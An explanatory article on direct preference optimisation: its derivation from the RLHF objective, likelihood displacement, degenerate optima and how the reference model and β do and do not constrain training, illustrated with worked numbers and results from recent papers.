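# Degenerate solutions and likelihood displacement in direct preference optimisation

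## What does direct preference optimisation train a model to do?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a response that a judge preferred, and a response that the judge liked less. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a longer procedure in which developers first train a separate model to score responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO uses a single loss function, without a scoring model or reinforcement learning. The loss depends on four numbers per comparison: the log-probabilities of the two responses under the model being trained, and their log-probabilities under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before DPO training.

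### The probability of a response

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each position the network turns the text so far into a vector, and a matrix turns that vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(token v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. One token's probability can therefore rise only if the total probability of the others falls.

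The probability of a response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09. The product of hundreds of such factors is tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three-token response, the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 ≈ −2.41. An ordinary 200-token answer can have a log-probability around −240. Such low values are normal for long text, and the important quantity during training is the change in log-probability.

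Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change a response's log-probability. Developers collect responses they want the model to reproduce and minimise −log π(y|x) on them, which raises the log-probability of each one. Most preference training starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, sometimes on the preferred responses themselves.

### Rewards, preferences and the KL penalty

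SFT needs good examples for the model to imitate. Comparisons between responses are often easier to collect, since a person who could not write the better response can still pick it out. A preference pair is a prompt x with a preferred response y+ and a dispreferred response y−.

To learn from such pairs, RLHF assumes that a hidden reward r(x,y) lies behind the judge's choices. The usual link between reward and choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that the judge prefers y+ to y− as

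p(y+ over y−) = σ( r(x,y+) − r(x,y−) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each is predicted to be preferred with probability one half. If one response's reward is higher by 2, that probability rises to 0.88. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

Once developers have fitted a reward to the comparisons, they train the language model π to maximise

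E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E is over prompts and over responses that π itself generates. The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the model's own responses; it is zero when the model and the reference model π_ref agree and grows as they part. The constant β sets the price of departure. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the fitted reward is accurate only near the kind of text it came from, and without a penalty the model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

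### Deriving the loss

The derivation turns this objective into a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the pairs. Lambert writes out the algebra line by line in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. The main steps are as follows.

Dividing the objective by −β turns maximising it into minimising the average of

log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

The denominator is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. It would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all responses. It doesn't, so one divides it by its sum, the normalising constant Z(x). The quantity to minimise then becomes a KL divergence between π and the normalised distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy (the field's word for a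 model seen as a way of choosing responses) is therefore

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In practice nobody can compute this, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log [ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

So the reward of a response is, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, β times the log of how much more likely the optimal policy makes it than the reference model does. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β · log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What is left contains nothing but probabilities of the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable model in place of the optimal one and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences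 as likely as possible. For one pair, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · log [ π(y+|x) / π_ref(y+|x) ] − β · log [ π(y−|x) / π_ref(y−|x) ] )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The KL penalty no longer appears as a term of its own. Its traces are the factor β and the reference probabilities inside the ratios.

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and under the reference model. It is positive for a response that training has made more likely and negative for one it has made less likely. Regrouping the same four log-probabilities gives another useful quantity, the margin: log π(y+|x) − log π(y−|x). In those terms the loss is

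L = −log σ( β · [ margin of the model − margin of the reference model ] )

Many papers apply the word "margin" to the whole expression inside σ. Here that expression is the implicit-reward gap.

### The loss and gradient in numbers

If the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the dispreferred response −38, the margin is −2. The model being trained starts as a copy of the reference, so its margin is also −2, the implicit-reward gap is zero, and the loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2 = 0.693. Every pair starts at this loss, whichever response was likelier under the reference model. If training raises the margin to +18 and β is 0.1, the gap is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss falls to −log σ(2) = 0.127. The model's two log-probabilities affect the loss only through their difference, which can grow when both rise, when both fall, or when the preferred one rises and the dispreferred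 one falls.

*MINT* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 1,956 pairs of emotional-support responses. The loss on held-out pairs fell from 0.69 to 0.34 while the average implicit-reward gap grew to roughly 1.8. A pair with a gap of 1.8 would have a loss of only 0.15. The average loss was higher because the model still ranked about 16% of the held-out pairs the wrong way round, and misranked pairs have high losses. A gap of −1, for example, gives a loss of 1.31.

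Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, downhill. For one pair the gradient is

∇L = −β · σ( r̂(x,y−) − r̂(x,y+) ) · [ ∇log π(y+|x) − ∇log π(y−|x) ]

with r̂ for the implicit reward. The bracket sets the direction: a downhill step follows the gradient that raises the preferred response's log-probability, minus the gradient that raises the dispreferred one's. Rafailov and colleagues label these two parts "increase likelihood" and "decrease likelihood", which is accurate for each part alone. Both parts act on the same parameters at once, though, so neither label guarantees what happens to its own response.

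The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how badly the implicit rewards currently order the pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair starts with a weight of 1/2, which shrinks continuously as the gap grows. In the example above, the weight is 0.12 when the gap is 2. It never reaches zero, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly still contributes to the update, though less and less. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

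β appears twice, outside as a multiplier on the step and inside the weight. The inner role is the one to remember. With β at 0.1 a margin has to move by 20 to bring the loss down to 0.127, and with β at 0.01 it has to move by 200. A small β therefore permits, and in a long run encourages, a much larger departure from the reference model.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

The derivation does not depend on who wrote the two responses, but the results of training may. For on-policy pairs, developers sample two responses from the model being trained and have people or another model rank them. Off-policy pairs come from other models or from people, usually through a public dataset. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues outline, developers sample both responses from the reference model, so the data are on-policy at the first step and become less so as training changes the model. If developers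 use an existing dataset and its source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first running SFT on the preferred responses and using the resulting model as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the source model.

Online DPO goes further and draws fresh pairs throughout training. *Ministral 3* (2026), a paper on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes one version. The current model generates two responses, a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one, and those probabilities weight the loss. A response that falls into an endless loop automatically counts as the worse one. Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO did. However, it requires a reward model and text generation during training, two things DPO was meant to avoid.

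### Who still uses it

In 2024, DPO could make up most of a model's alignment training. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* lists the post-training of Llama 3, which Meta released that July, as six rounds of SFT and DPO with no online reinforcement learning. In the model reports of 2025 and 2026, DPO is more often one short stage among several and appears mostly in small and open models.

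*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, explains why its developers used DPO. Further SFT on reasoning text from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, made their own model worse, but pairing the same text with worse responses and training on the contrast improved it. This approach, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair, not on the quality of either one. The pairs are entirely off-policy, since the preferred responses come from Qwen3-32B and the dispreferred ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a very weak model in the same family.

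Others have reused both the idea and the data. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, put a 16-billion-parameter model from the chip maker AMD through SFT, then DPO on 150,000 such pairs, then reinforcement learning. Their first DPO run converged but made the model less accurate. They traced the drop to a mechanism that spreads work among the model's specialised sub-networks, and fixed it by switching that mechanism off during DPO. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, used DPO still more sparingly on a one-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 140 updates of 128 pairs each between distillation from a teacher model and reinforcement learning. They average the log-ratio over a response's tokens instead of summing it, so their β of 5 is not directly comparable with a β of 0.1 on the sums. For two responses of 1,000 tokens each, it is equivalent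 to 0.005 on the sums. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), from the company Liquid AI, describes a family of losses with the same normalisation.

DPO can also be the last stage of training. Mistral applies the online version to its reasoning models after reinforcement learning to improve their conversation, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) gives Meta's sequence as light SFT, online reinforcement learning and light DPO. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports on image generators and finds that DPO combined with GRPO, a method that scores groups of sampled outputs against each other, has become the standard for their reinforcement-learning stage.

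Many developers do not use DPO. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes a pipeline of SFT, reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and distillation from several teachers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the successor's preference training was mainly RLHF. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert says that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and he suspects that most labs have the engineering resources to use a method that could produce better models.

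### The preferred response becomes less likely

Anyone who trains with DPO can log the two log-probabilities separately, and the result is often a surprise. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks them for GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements on chatbot answers. The averages over the 100 pairs were:

| Epoch (pass through the data) | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
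|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The margin that the loss is meant to increase has grown elevenfold, but the preferred responses have lost 61 units of log-probability, so a typical one is now less likely by a factor of more than 10^26. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is an extreme amount of training; Prignano and colleagues made a single pass.

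The fall also happens in shorter runs. Lambert shows the preferred response becoming less likely during a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the log-probabilities of both responses can fall in Pythia-410M, another small model, even as the gap between them widens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, cite six earlier papers with the same observation and call it likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses over training, even though the loss has gone down.

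## In what ways can the objective be satisfied?

For a single pair, the DPO loss depends on the policy's probabilities only through the ratio π(y+|x) / π(y−|x), so multiplying both by the same factor, even one millionth, leaves the loss unchanged. A developer can infer from a low loss that the preferred response has become more likely relative to the other since the start of training, but not how likely either response is now.

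### One loss, three policies

Take a reference model that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.10, the dispreferred response 0.10, and all other responses together 0.80. Training could turn it into any of these policies:

| Outcome | Preferred | Dispreferred | Everything else | Implicit rewards (β = 0.1) | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.18 and +0.04 | 0.85 |
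| One rises, one falls | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | +0.07 and −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both fall | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | −0.09 and −0.23 | 0.10 |

In every row, the preferred response is four times as likely as the dispreferred one. The implicit-reward gap is 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139, and the loss is −log σ(0.139) = 0.626, down from 0.693 at the start. The KL figures assume that the other responses keep the same probabilities relative to one another. The policy that lowers the probability of both responses has a much smaller KL divergence from the reference than the policy that raises both, because it shifts only 0.15 of the total probability, compared with 0.55.

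All three policies are consistent with the derivation, because each is optimal for some reward function. If every response's reward equals its implicit reward under a policy, the formula for π_opt returns that policy. The difference in reward between y+ and y− is the same under all three reward functions. The functions differ in how the rewards of y+ and y− compare with those of the other responses the model could have written, which a judge who saw only the pair did not assess.

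### What the model learns, and when that is wanted

Real responses are so improbable that users will hardly ever see y+ word for word. In practice, training matters because it changes how the model writes similar text, which the same parameters produce. If both log-probabilities rise, DPO works rather like SFT on the whole pair, and the model learns to imitate both responses, the preferred one more strongly. If the preferred response's log-probability rises and the other's falls, the model learns to imitate the preferred response and avoid the other, as most people expect of preference training. If both fall, the model learns to avoid both, and the pair contains no example of what to write instead.

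Which of these outcomes is best depends on how good the training responses are compared with what the model already writes. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose answers typically score 9 out of 10, trained on pairs of responses that score 8 and 6. Imitating the 8 would make the model worse, so it is better to lower the probability of both. This situation is common. In UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 preference pairs, roughly 80% of the preferred responses come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which researchers often train on this dataset.

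D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the idea with two losses that do specify a direction. One raises the preferred response and lowers the dispreferred one, and the other lowers both. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts and measured the change on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the change in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints:

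| Source of the preferred responses | One up, one down | Both down | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | +0.80 | +2.70 | +1.10 |
| The model's own better answer of two | +4.65 | +3.65 | +4.00 |
| GPT-4-turbo's light revision of the model's answer | +7.65 | −1.05 | +0.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | −1.70 | −6.50 | −5.00 |

Choosing the best checkpoint inflates every score, but averaging over all 18 doesn't change which of the two directed losses did better on the weaker responses or on the revisions. As predicted, lowering the likelihood of both responses worked better when the preferred responses were poor for this model, and raising the likelihood of the preferred one worked far better when they were good. The last row is harder to reconcile with the prediction. GPT-4-turbo's answers were much better than the model's own, yet all three losses made the model worse,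 while plain SFT on the same answers improved it by 2.45 points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between two independently written answers, any of which the model can use to lower the loss. The result therefore depends only partly on the quality of the preferred response.

The right outcome is clearer in some cases. In safety training, the dispreferred response may be something the model should never produce, such as working instructions for a weapon. In the example above, the policy that raises both probabilities produces that response 15% of the time instead of 10%, at a lower loss than before. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) warn of this in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They also warn of the reverse problem, in which training lowers the probability of a preferred response that the model should learn to produce.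 That response might be an expert's demonstration, a correct solution to a mathematics or coding problem, or the output of a stronger model that developers want a smaller one to copy. *mDPO* (2024), which studies models that take images as well as text, also criticises DPO for lowering the probability of preferred responses, and adds a term to the loss to counter this. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues concede that the right outcome is sometimes unclear, for instance when both responses come from a model that is still in training.

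### The same recipe on two models

The loss does not determine which outcome a run will reach. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. They used the same settings for both models: no SFT beforehand, a β of 0.1, a batch size of 16 and one pass through the data. Both runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

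On held-out pairs, the margin grew in both models. The two log-probabilities drifted upwards in Mistral, mainly towards the end of training, and downwards in Llama. These changes were small compared with those in the GPT-2 run described earlier, at most about 25 units for Mistral and 15 for Llama. The two log-probabilities also rose and fell together from step to step, which Yuan, Zeng and colleagues attribute to an overlap between the gradients of the two responses.

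The Mistral result is based on one plot. In its discussion of further runs on the same data, the paper describes a joint fall as the usual tendency under DPO. The plot is evidence that a joint rise can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

A single run can also pass from one outcome to another. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues followed 100 held-out pairs from each of their datasets. In every case, DPO first resembled the loss that raises the likelihood of preferred responses, then for the rest of training resembled the loss that lowers the likelihood of both responses. A developer who checks the log-probabilities only early in training could therefore wrongly conclude that DPO is making preferred responses more likely.

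### Displacement, benign and catastrophic

The last row of the first table is a case of likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues define formally by two conditions. With θ_init and θ_fin for the model's parameters before and after training on a dataset D, these are:

L(θ_fin) < L(θ_init)

(1/|D|) Σ log π_fin(y+|x) < (1/|D|) Σ log π_init(y+|x)

with both sums over the pairs in D. The first condition excludes runs that simply failed. For an individual pair, the second becomes log π_fin(y+|x) < log π_init(y+|x). Because the dataset version uses averages, a run can count as displaced even though many of its preferred responses have become more likely. The dispreferred response doesn't appear in the second condition. But if the loss on a pair has fallen and its preferred response has lost probability, the dispreferred response must have lost a larger fraction of its own.

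Razin and colleagues classify displacement by which responses gain the lost probability. It is benign if those responses are as preferable as y+, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable. Their simplest experiments use one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell in some runs from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. But the tokens that gained probability included "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space in front, which mean the same thing, so a user would notice nothing. However, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

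The definition doesn't cover responses that are only slightly worse than y+. Applying it also requires judging the quality of responses, which can't be done from log-probabilities. In the worked example, displacement adds 0.15 to "everything else", and the only way to find out whether that is benign is to generate responses from the trained model and assess them.

### A low loss with the wrong ranking

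The discussion so far assumes that the reference model assigns the two responses equal probability. If it assigns the dispreferred response a higher probability, the loss on that pair can be low even though the trained model still ranks the dispreferred response above the preferred one.

Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the dispreferred response 0.40, a log-probability margin of about −3. After training, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.27, a margin of about −1. The preferred response is five times as likely as before, so there is no displacement. With β at 1, the implicit-reward gap is 2, the loss has fallen to 0.127, and the weight on the pair's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. But the model is still 2.7 times as likely to produce the dispreferred response as the preferred one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within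 Reference-based Preference Optimization*, use these same margins to illustrate what they call premature satisfaction, in which the training signal fades because the model has improved on the reference, even though it still favours the dispreferred response.

This illustration uses a β ten times the common value of 0.1. At 0.1, the same pair would have a gap of only 0.2 and a weight of 0.45, so the signal would hardly have faded. The problem is serious only when β times the reference model's error is large.

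Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had already worked out the exact threshold. Let c be the amount by which the reference favours the dispreferred response, log π_ref(y−|x) − log π_ref(y+|x). The model ranks the pair correctly when its own margin reaches zero. At that point the margin has risen by c and the implicit-reward gap is βc, so the ranking is correct if and only if the loss on the pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1:

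| Reference model's error c | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Gradient weight at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Errors of 50 are not unusual. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 47 in the margins that Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigns to a version of UltraFeedback.

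Wrong starting orders are common too. Yuan, Yu and colleagues report that about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs have a negative reference margin, even when the reference is a model that has already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues arrive at 45.5% by a slightly different test, which asks whether the policy that maximises the RLHF objective would itself rank the pair wrongly. By the formula for π_opt, that policy's margin is

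margin of the reference model + ( r(x,y+) − r(x,y−) ) / β

and the second term averaged only 0.20 in their data, so the two tests come to nearly the same thing. An average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 means a reward difference of 0.02. On the Bradley-Terry scale, judges would then be choosing almost at random, which suggests that the reward scores were not on that scale. A more realistic difference would lower the 45.5% somewhat. Even if three judges in four preferred y+, though, the second term would be 11, still small against a spread of 47.

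### Do DPO and RLHF part ways here?

Yang and colleagues use the same formula to argue for a stronger conclusion, that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the optimal RLHF policy ranks every pair correctly. Otherwise, they say, RLHF settles on a negative margin while DPO keeps raising the margin indefinitely. They use the term "undesirable solution space" for the set of policies whose margin is negative but higher than the reference model's.

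This is hard to reconcile with a theorem from Chen and colleagues. Given the true proportion of judges who prefer each response, perfectly optimising either objective produces the same ratio between the two responses' probabilities, even when that ratio favours the dispreferred response. For example, if β is 1, the reference margin (the log of this ratio under the reference model) is −3 and three in four judges prefer y+, both objectives give a margin of −3 + ln 3 ≈ −1.9. When a pair has only one recorded label and the loss treats it as certain, the margin grows without limit, whether or not the reference ranked the pair correctly. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein et al., 2024) shows that DPO then has no finite optimum, which gives rise to degenerate solutions.

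The remaining concern is that training slows in the undesirable region, because updates get weaker before the model ranks the preferred response higher. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a DPO update there still favours a higher margin, so the region contains no minimum where a model could settle. To observe the slowdown, they deliberately degraded the reference model by running SFT on dispreferred responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remainder. No pairs were in the region at the start, when the model and reference were identical. The share of pairs in the region rose as margins improved and fell again as the model began to rank pairs correctly, but many pairs stalled just short of the correct ranking.

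Ordinary reference models give similar results. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 of its training pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margins of pairs already ranked correctly. In a run by Yuan, Yu and colleagues on UltraFeedback, the final model ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly. Replacing every negative reference margin with zero, which removes premature satisfaction, raised that to 60.4%. About 40% of pairs were still ranked wrongly, so premature satisfaction explains only a small part of the failure in that run.

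### How much the wrong order matters

A wrong ranking is weaker evidence of a bad model than it seems. One reason is that preferred responses tend to be longer, and longer responses have lower probabilities. On one validation set, four well-known preference-tuned models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability, but 53% to 54% when Chen and colleagues averaged over tokens. Two of the four were not DPO models, so low accuracy isn't limited to DPO. Another reason is that labels can be wrong. Yuan, Yu and colleagues note that the reference model's ranking is sometimes correct when the label is not, in which case their correction would amplify the mistake.

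Better ranking does not reliably mean better text. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's output to a rival's. The two rose together while the model was close to its starting point, but further away, accuracy kept improving as the win rate fell.

The most striking case comes from the experiments of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, where the dispreferred response was the model's own output and the preferred response was GPT-4-turbo's edited version. Before training, the model assigned a much higher probability to its own output. Training made the implicit-reward gap positive but did not reverse this initial difference, so on held-out pairs the unedited answers remained more likely on average. This dataset also produced the largest gain in the study, 7.65 points.

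## Why does the reference model not rule out degenerate solutions?

The objective behind DPO penalises a policy for moving away from the reference model, but this penalty does not necessarily stop training before preferred responses become vanishingly rare. It determines the best policy for a given reward without limiting the reward itself. The formula for π_opt multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x,y)/β), so if one response's reward is infinitely higher than another's, the other response gets a probability of zero at any β.

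In RLHF, developers first fit the reward, then hold it fixed at finite values while they train the policy with a KL penalty on text the policy generates. In DPO, the same parameters define both the reward and the policy, so the reward changes as the policy trains, and the size of the reward differences depends on the preference data.

### An optimum at infinity

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* works out the consequences in a simple setting. The dataset has n preference pairs, no response appears in more than one pair, and the policy has a separate parameter for every response.

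1. Write Δ for the implicit-reward gap of a pair. The loss on that pair is −log σ(Δ).
2. Since the pairs share no responses and no parameters, each gap can take any value whatever the others are. Minimising the total loss therefore means minimising the loss on each pair separately.
3. The function −log σ(Δ) falls whenever Δ rises, and approaches zero without reaching it. No finite gap is optimal, so every gap must go to infinity.
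4. The gap equals β · log [ π(y+) π_ref(y−) / ( π(y−) π_ref(y+) ) ]. The reference probabilities are fixed and positive, and π(y+) cannot exceed 1. The ratio can only become infinite if π(y−) goes to zero.

Conversely, any policy that gives every dispreferred response zero probability and every preferred response positive probability has an infinite gap on every pair, and so zero loss. These policies are exactly the global minimisers. Preferred responses need only have positive probability, so a policy that gives each of them a probability of 10^−100 and puts the remaining probability on text from outside the dataset has the same loss as one that produces only preferred responses.

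A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a real network can only approach these solutions, and the preferred response's probability may fall towards zero as it does. Suppose the reference model gives both responses the same probability, and training takes the preferred one to 10^−k and the dispreferred one to 10^−2k. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.095 when k is 10 and about 10^−10 when k is 100, so both probabilities approach zero as the loss does. The paper suggests viewing this as a classic case of overfitting, except that an overfitted model usually reproduces its training examples too readily, whereas this one might almost never write anything like the preferred responses.

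### What β changes

β multiplies the change in the margin, so for any positive β the gap is infinite only if the margin is. A larger β does change how the margin grows. Treat the rise in the margin, m, as a single number that gradient descent adjusts directly. Its rate of increase is β · σ(−βm), which is positive for every m. Solving this equation gives the following values, with training time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate:

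| Training time | Rise in margin, β = 0.1 | Rise in margin, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 10^3 | 21.8 | 6.9 |
| 10^6 | 92 | 13.8 |
| 10^12 | 230 | 27.6 |

The larger β moves the margin faster at first, because it multiplies the gradient, and more slowly later, because the weight on the pair shrinks sooner. Neither value stops the margin from growing, but at β = 1 the last doubling in the table takes a million times as long as all the training before it. A high β can therefore keep the margin modest in any run that a developer could afford. It does not determine whether the two log-probabilities rise or fall while the margin grows.

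### How realistic are the assumptions?

If a proportion p of judges prefer y+ and the data include this proportion, the loss on the pair is −p log σ(Δ) − (1−p) log σ(−Δ). Its minimum is at Δ = ln( p/(1−p) ), which is finite unless the judges are unanimous. A single label per pair gives the same loss as unanimous judges, so it has no minimum at any finite Δ. When the data record disagreement, the margin rises by ln( p/(1−p) ) / β at the minimum, so making β ten times as large reduces the rise to a tenth.

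Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove a general version. If every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the pairs come from the reference model, DPO's optimum approaches the reference model as β grows and a policy that gives only the best response as β shrinks. With one label per pair, the minimisers do not depend on the reference model at any β. Public datasets often have only one label per pair, and collecting a few more would still leave some pairs with unanimous labels. If each judge independently prefers y+ with probability 0.75, three judges will be unanimous on 44% of pairs and ten judges on 6%, and each unanimous pair still has an infinite optimum.

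Degeneracy can be worse when preference pairs share responses. If A beats B and B beats C, minimising the loss drives both implicit reward gaps to infinity, so B must become infinitely less likely than A. B's probability therefore goes to zero, even though B is preferred to C. If C also beats A, the three gaps form a cycle and must add up to zero, and the loss is lowest when all of them are zero. A finite optimum requires every group of responses to lose at least one comparison to a response outside the group, because raising the probability of an unbeaten group relative to the rest always lowers the loss. A dataset with two long responses per prompt will almost never meet this requirement.

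The theorem assumes a separate parameter for every response. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* defends this assumption on the ground that language models have far more parameters than there are preference pairs. That supports the idea that a network could reach an extreme solution, but separate parameters also affect which solution training finds. If a prompt has one pair and each possible response has its own logit, a gradient step raises the logit of y+ and lowers that of y− by the same amount. The change in log π(y+) is then proportional to 1 − π(y+) + π(y−), which is always positive, so in the theorem's own setting, training on such a pair makes the preferred response more likely. The theorem proves that degenerate policies are among the optima, but not that training leads to them. In a real network, responses share parameters, and training can instead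 make the preferred response less likely, as the paper shows for a simplified bag-of-words model.

Developers usually stop DPO training after one to three passes through the data. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that such limits, along with weight decay and the constraints of the architecture, explain why DPO models still resemble their reference models. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the policy can be any distribution, but their best policies can differ when the policy is restricted. In a test with three possible responses, the researchers added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two learned policies were practically identical without the penalty and differed more as it grew stronger.

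How well DPO works can depend heavily on stopping early. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries with β at 0.01. The DPO model's win rate against its starting model was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three. The figure was only 36% in a similar run on UltraFeedback with a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, so a steady decline is not inevitable.

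### What ample data would change

The infinite optimum comes from having too few labels. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse the opposite case, in which the loss is an average over the full distribution of pairs and judgements. They compare two quantities for each response y:

- its true winning probability, which is the average probability that a judge prefers y to the opponents it meets in the data;
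- its model-implied winning probability, which is the average of σ( r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y′) ) over the same opponents y′.

According to their theorem, a small gradient step raises the probability of y if y's true winning probability exceeds the one the model implies, lowers it if the true winning probability is smaller, and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so every implied winning probability is one half. If a response wins 70% of its comparisons, its probability rises until the model implies 70%. If a response wins 40%, its probability falls, even though it is the preferred response in 40% of its pairs. With ample data, some preferred responses should therefore become less likely.

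The same theorem holds for a finite dataset, with observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. If a response appears only once, as the winner, its observed winning rate is 1. The implied rate is always lower, so every step should make the response more likely, which is the opposite of likelihood displacement. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the probabilities moved as predicted, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. After a step on many pairs together, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this to semantic correlation, meaning that an update for one response also changes the probabilities of others with related content. Their formula for the change in a response's log-probability omits such effects because it contains only that response's own gradient.

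Even with accurate winning probabilities, the DPO loss also leaves the overall probability of the responses in the data undetermined if the data cover only some of the possible responses. Kim and colleagues prove that any minimiser of the loss remains a minimiser if one multiplies the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor and distributes the remaining probability over unseen responses in any way. Cho argues informally in a short blog post, *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, that nothing in the loss makes a preferred training response likelier than an arbitrary sequence from outside the data. Cho proposes drawing the pairs from the current model, which adds a term to the gradient that moves probability towards pairs on which the loss is already low. This requires someone to judge new pairs throughout training, and the post includes no experiments.

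The freedom disappears only if the data cover every possible response. The preferences then determine the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses, and because the probabilities add up to 1, these ratios determine the whole policy. No dataset comes close to covering every response, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 10^1021 sequences of 200 tokens, and a typical dataset has two responses per prompt.

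### A regulariser computed on too few responses

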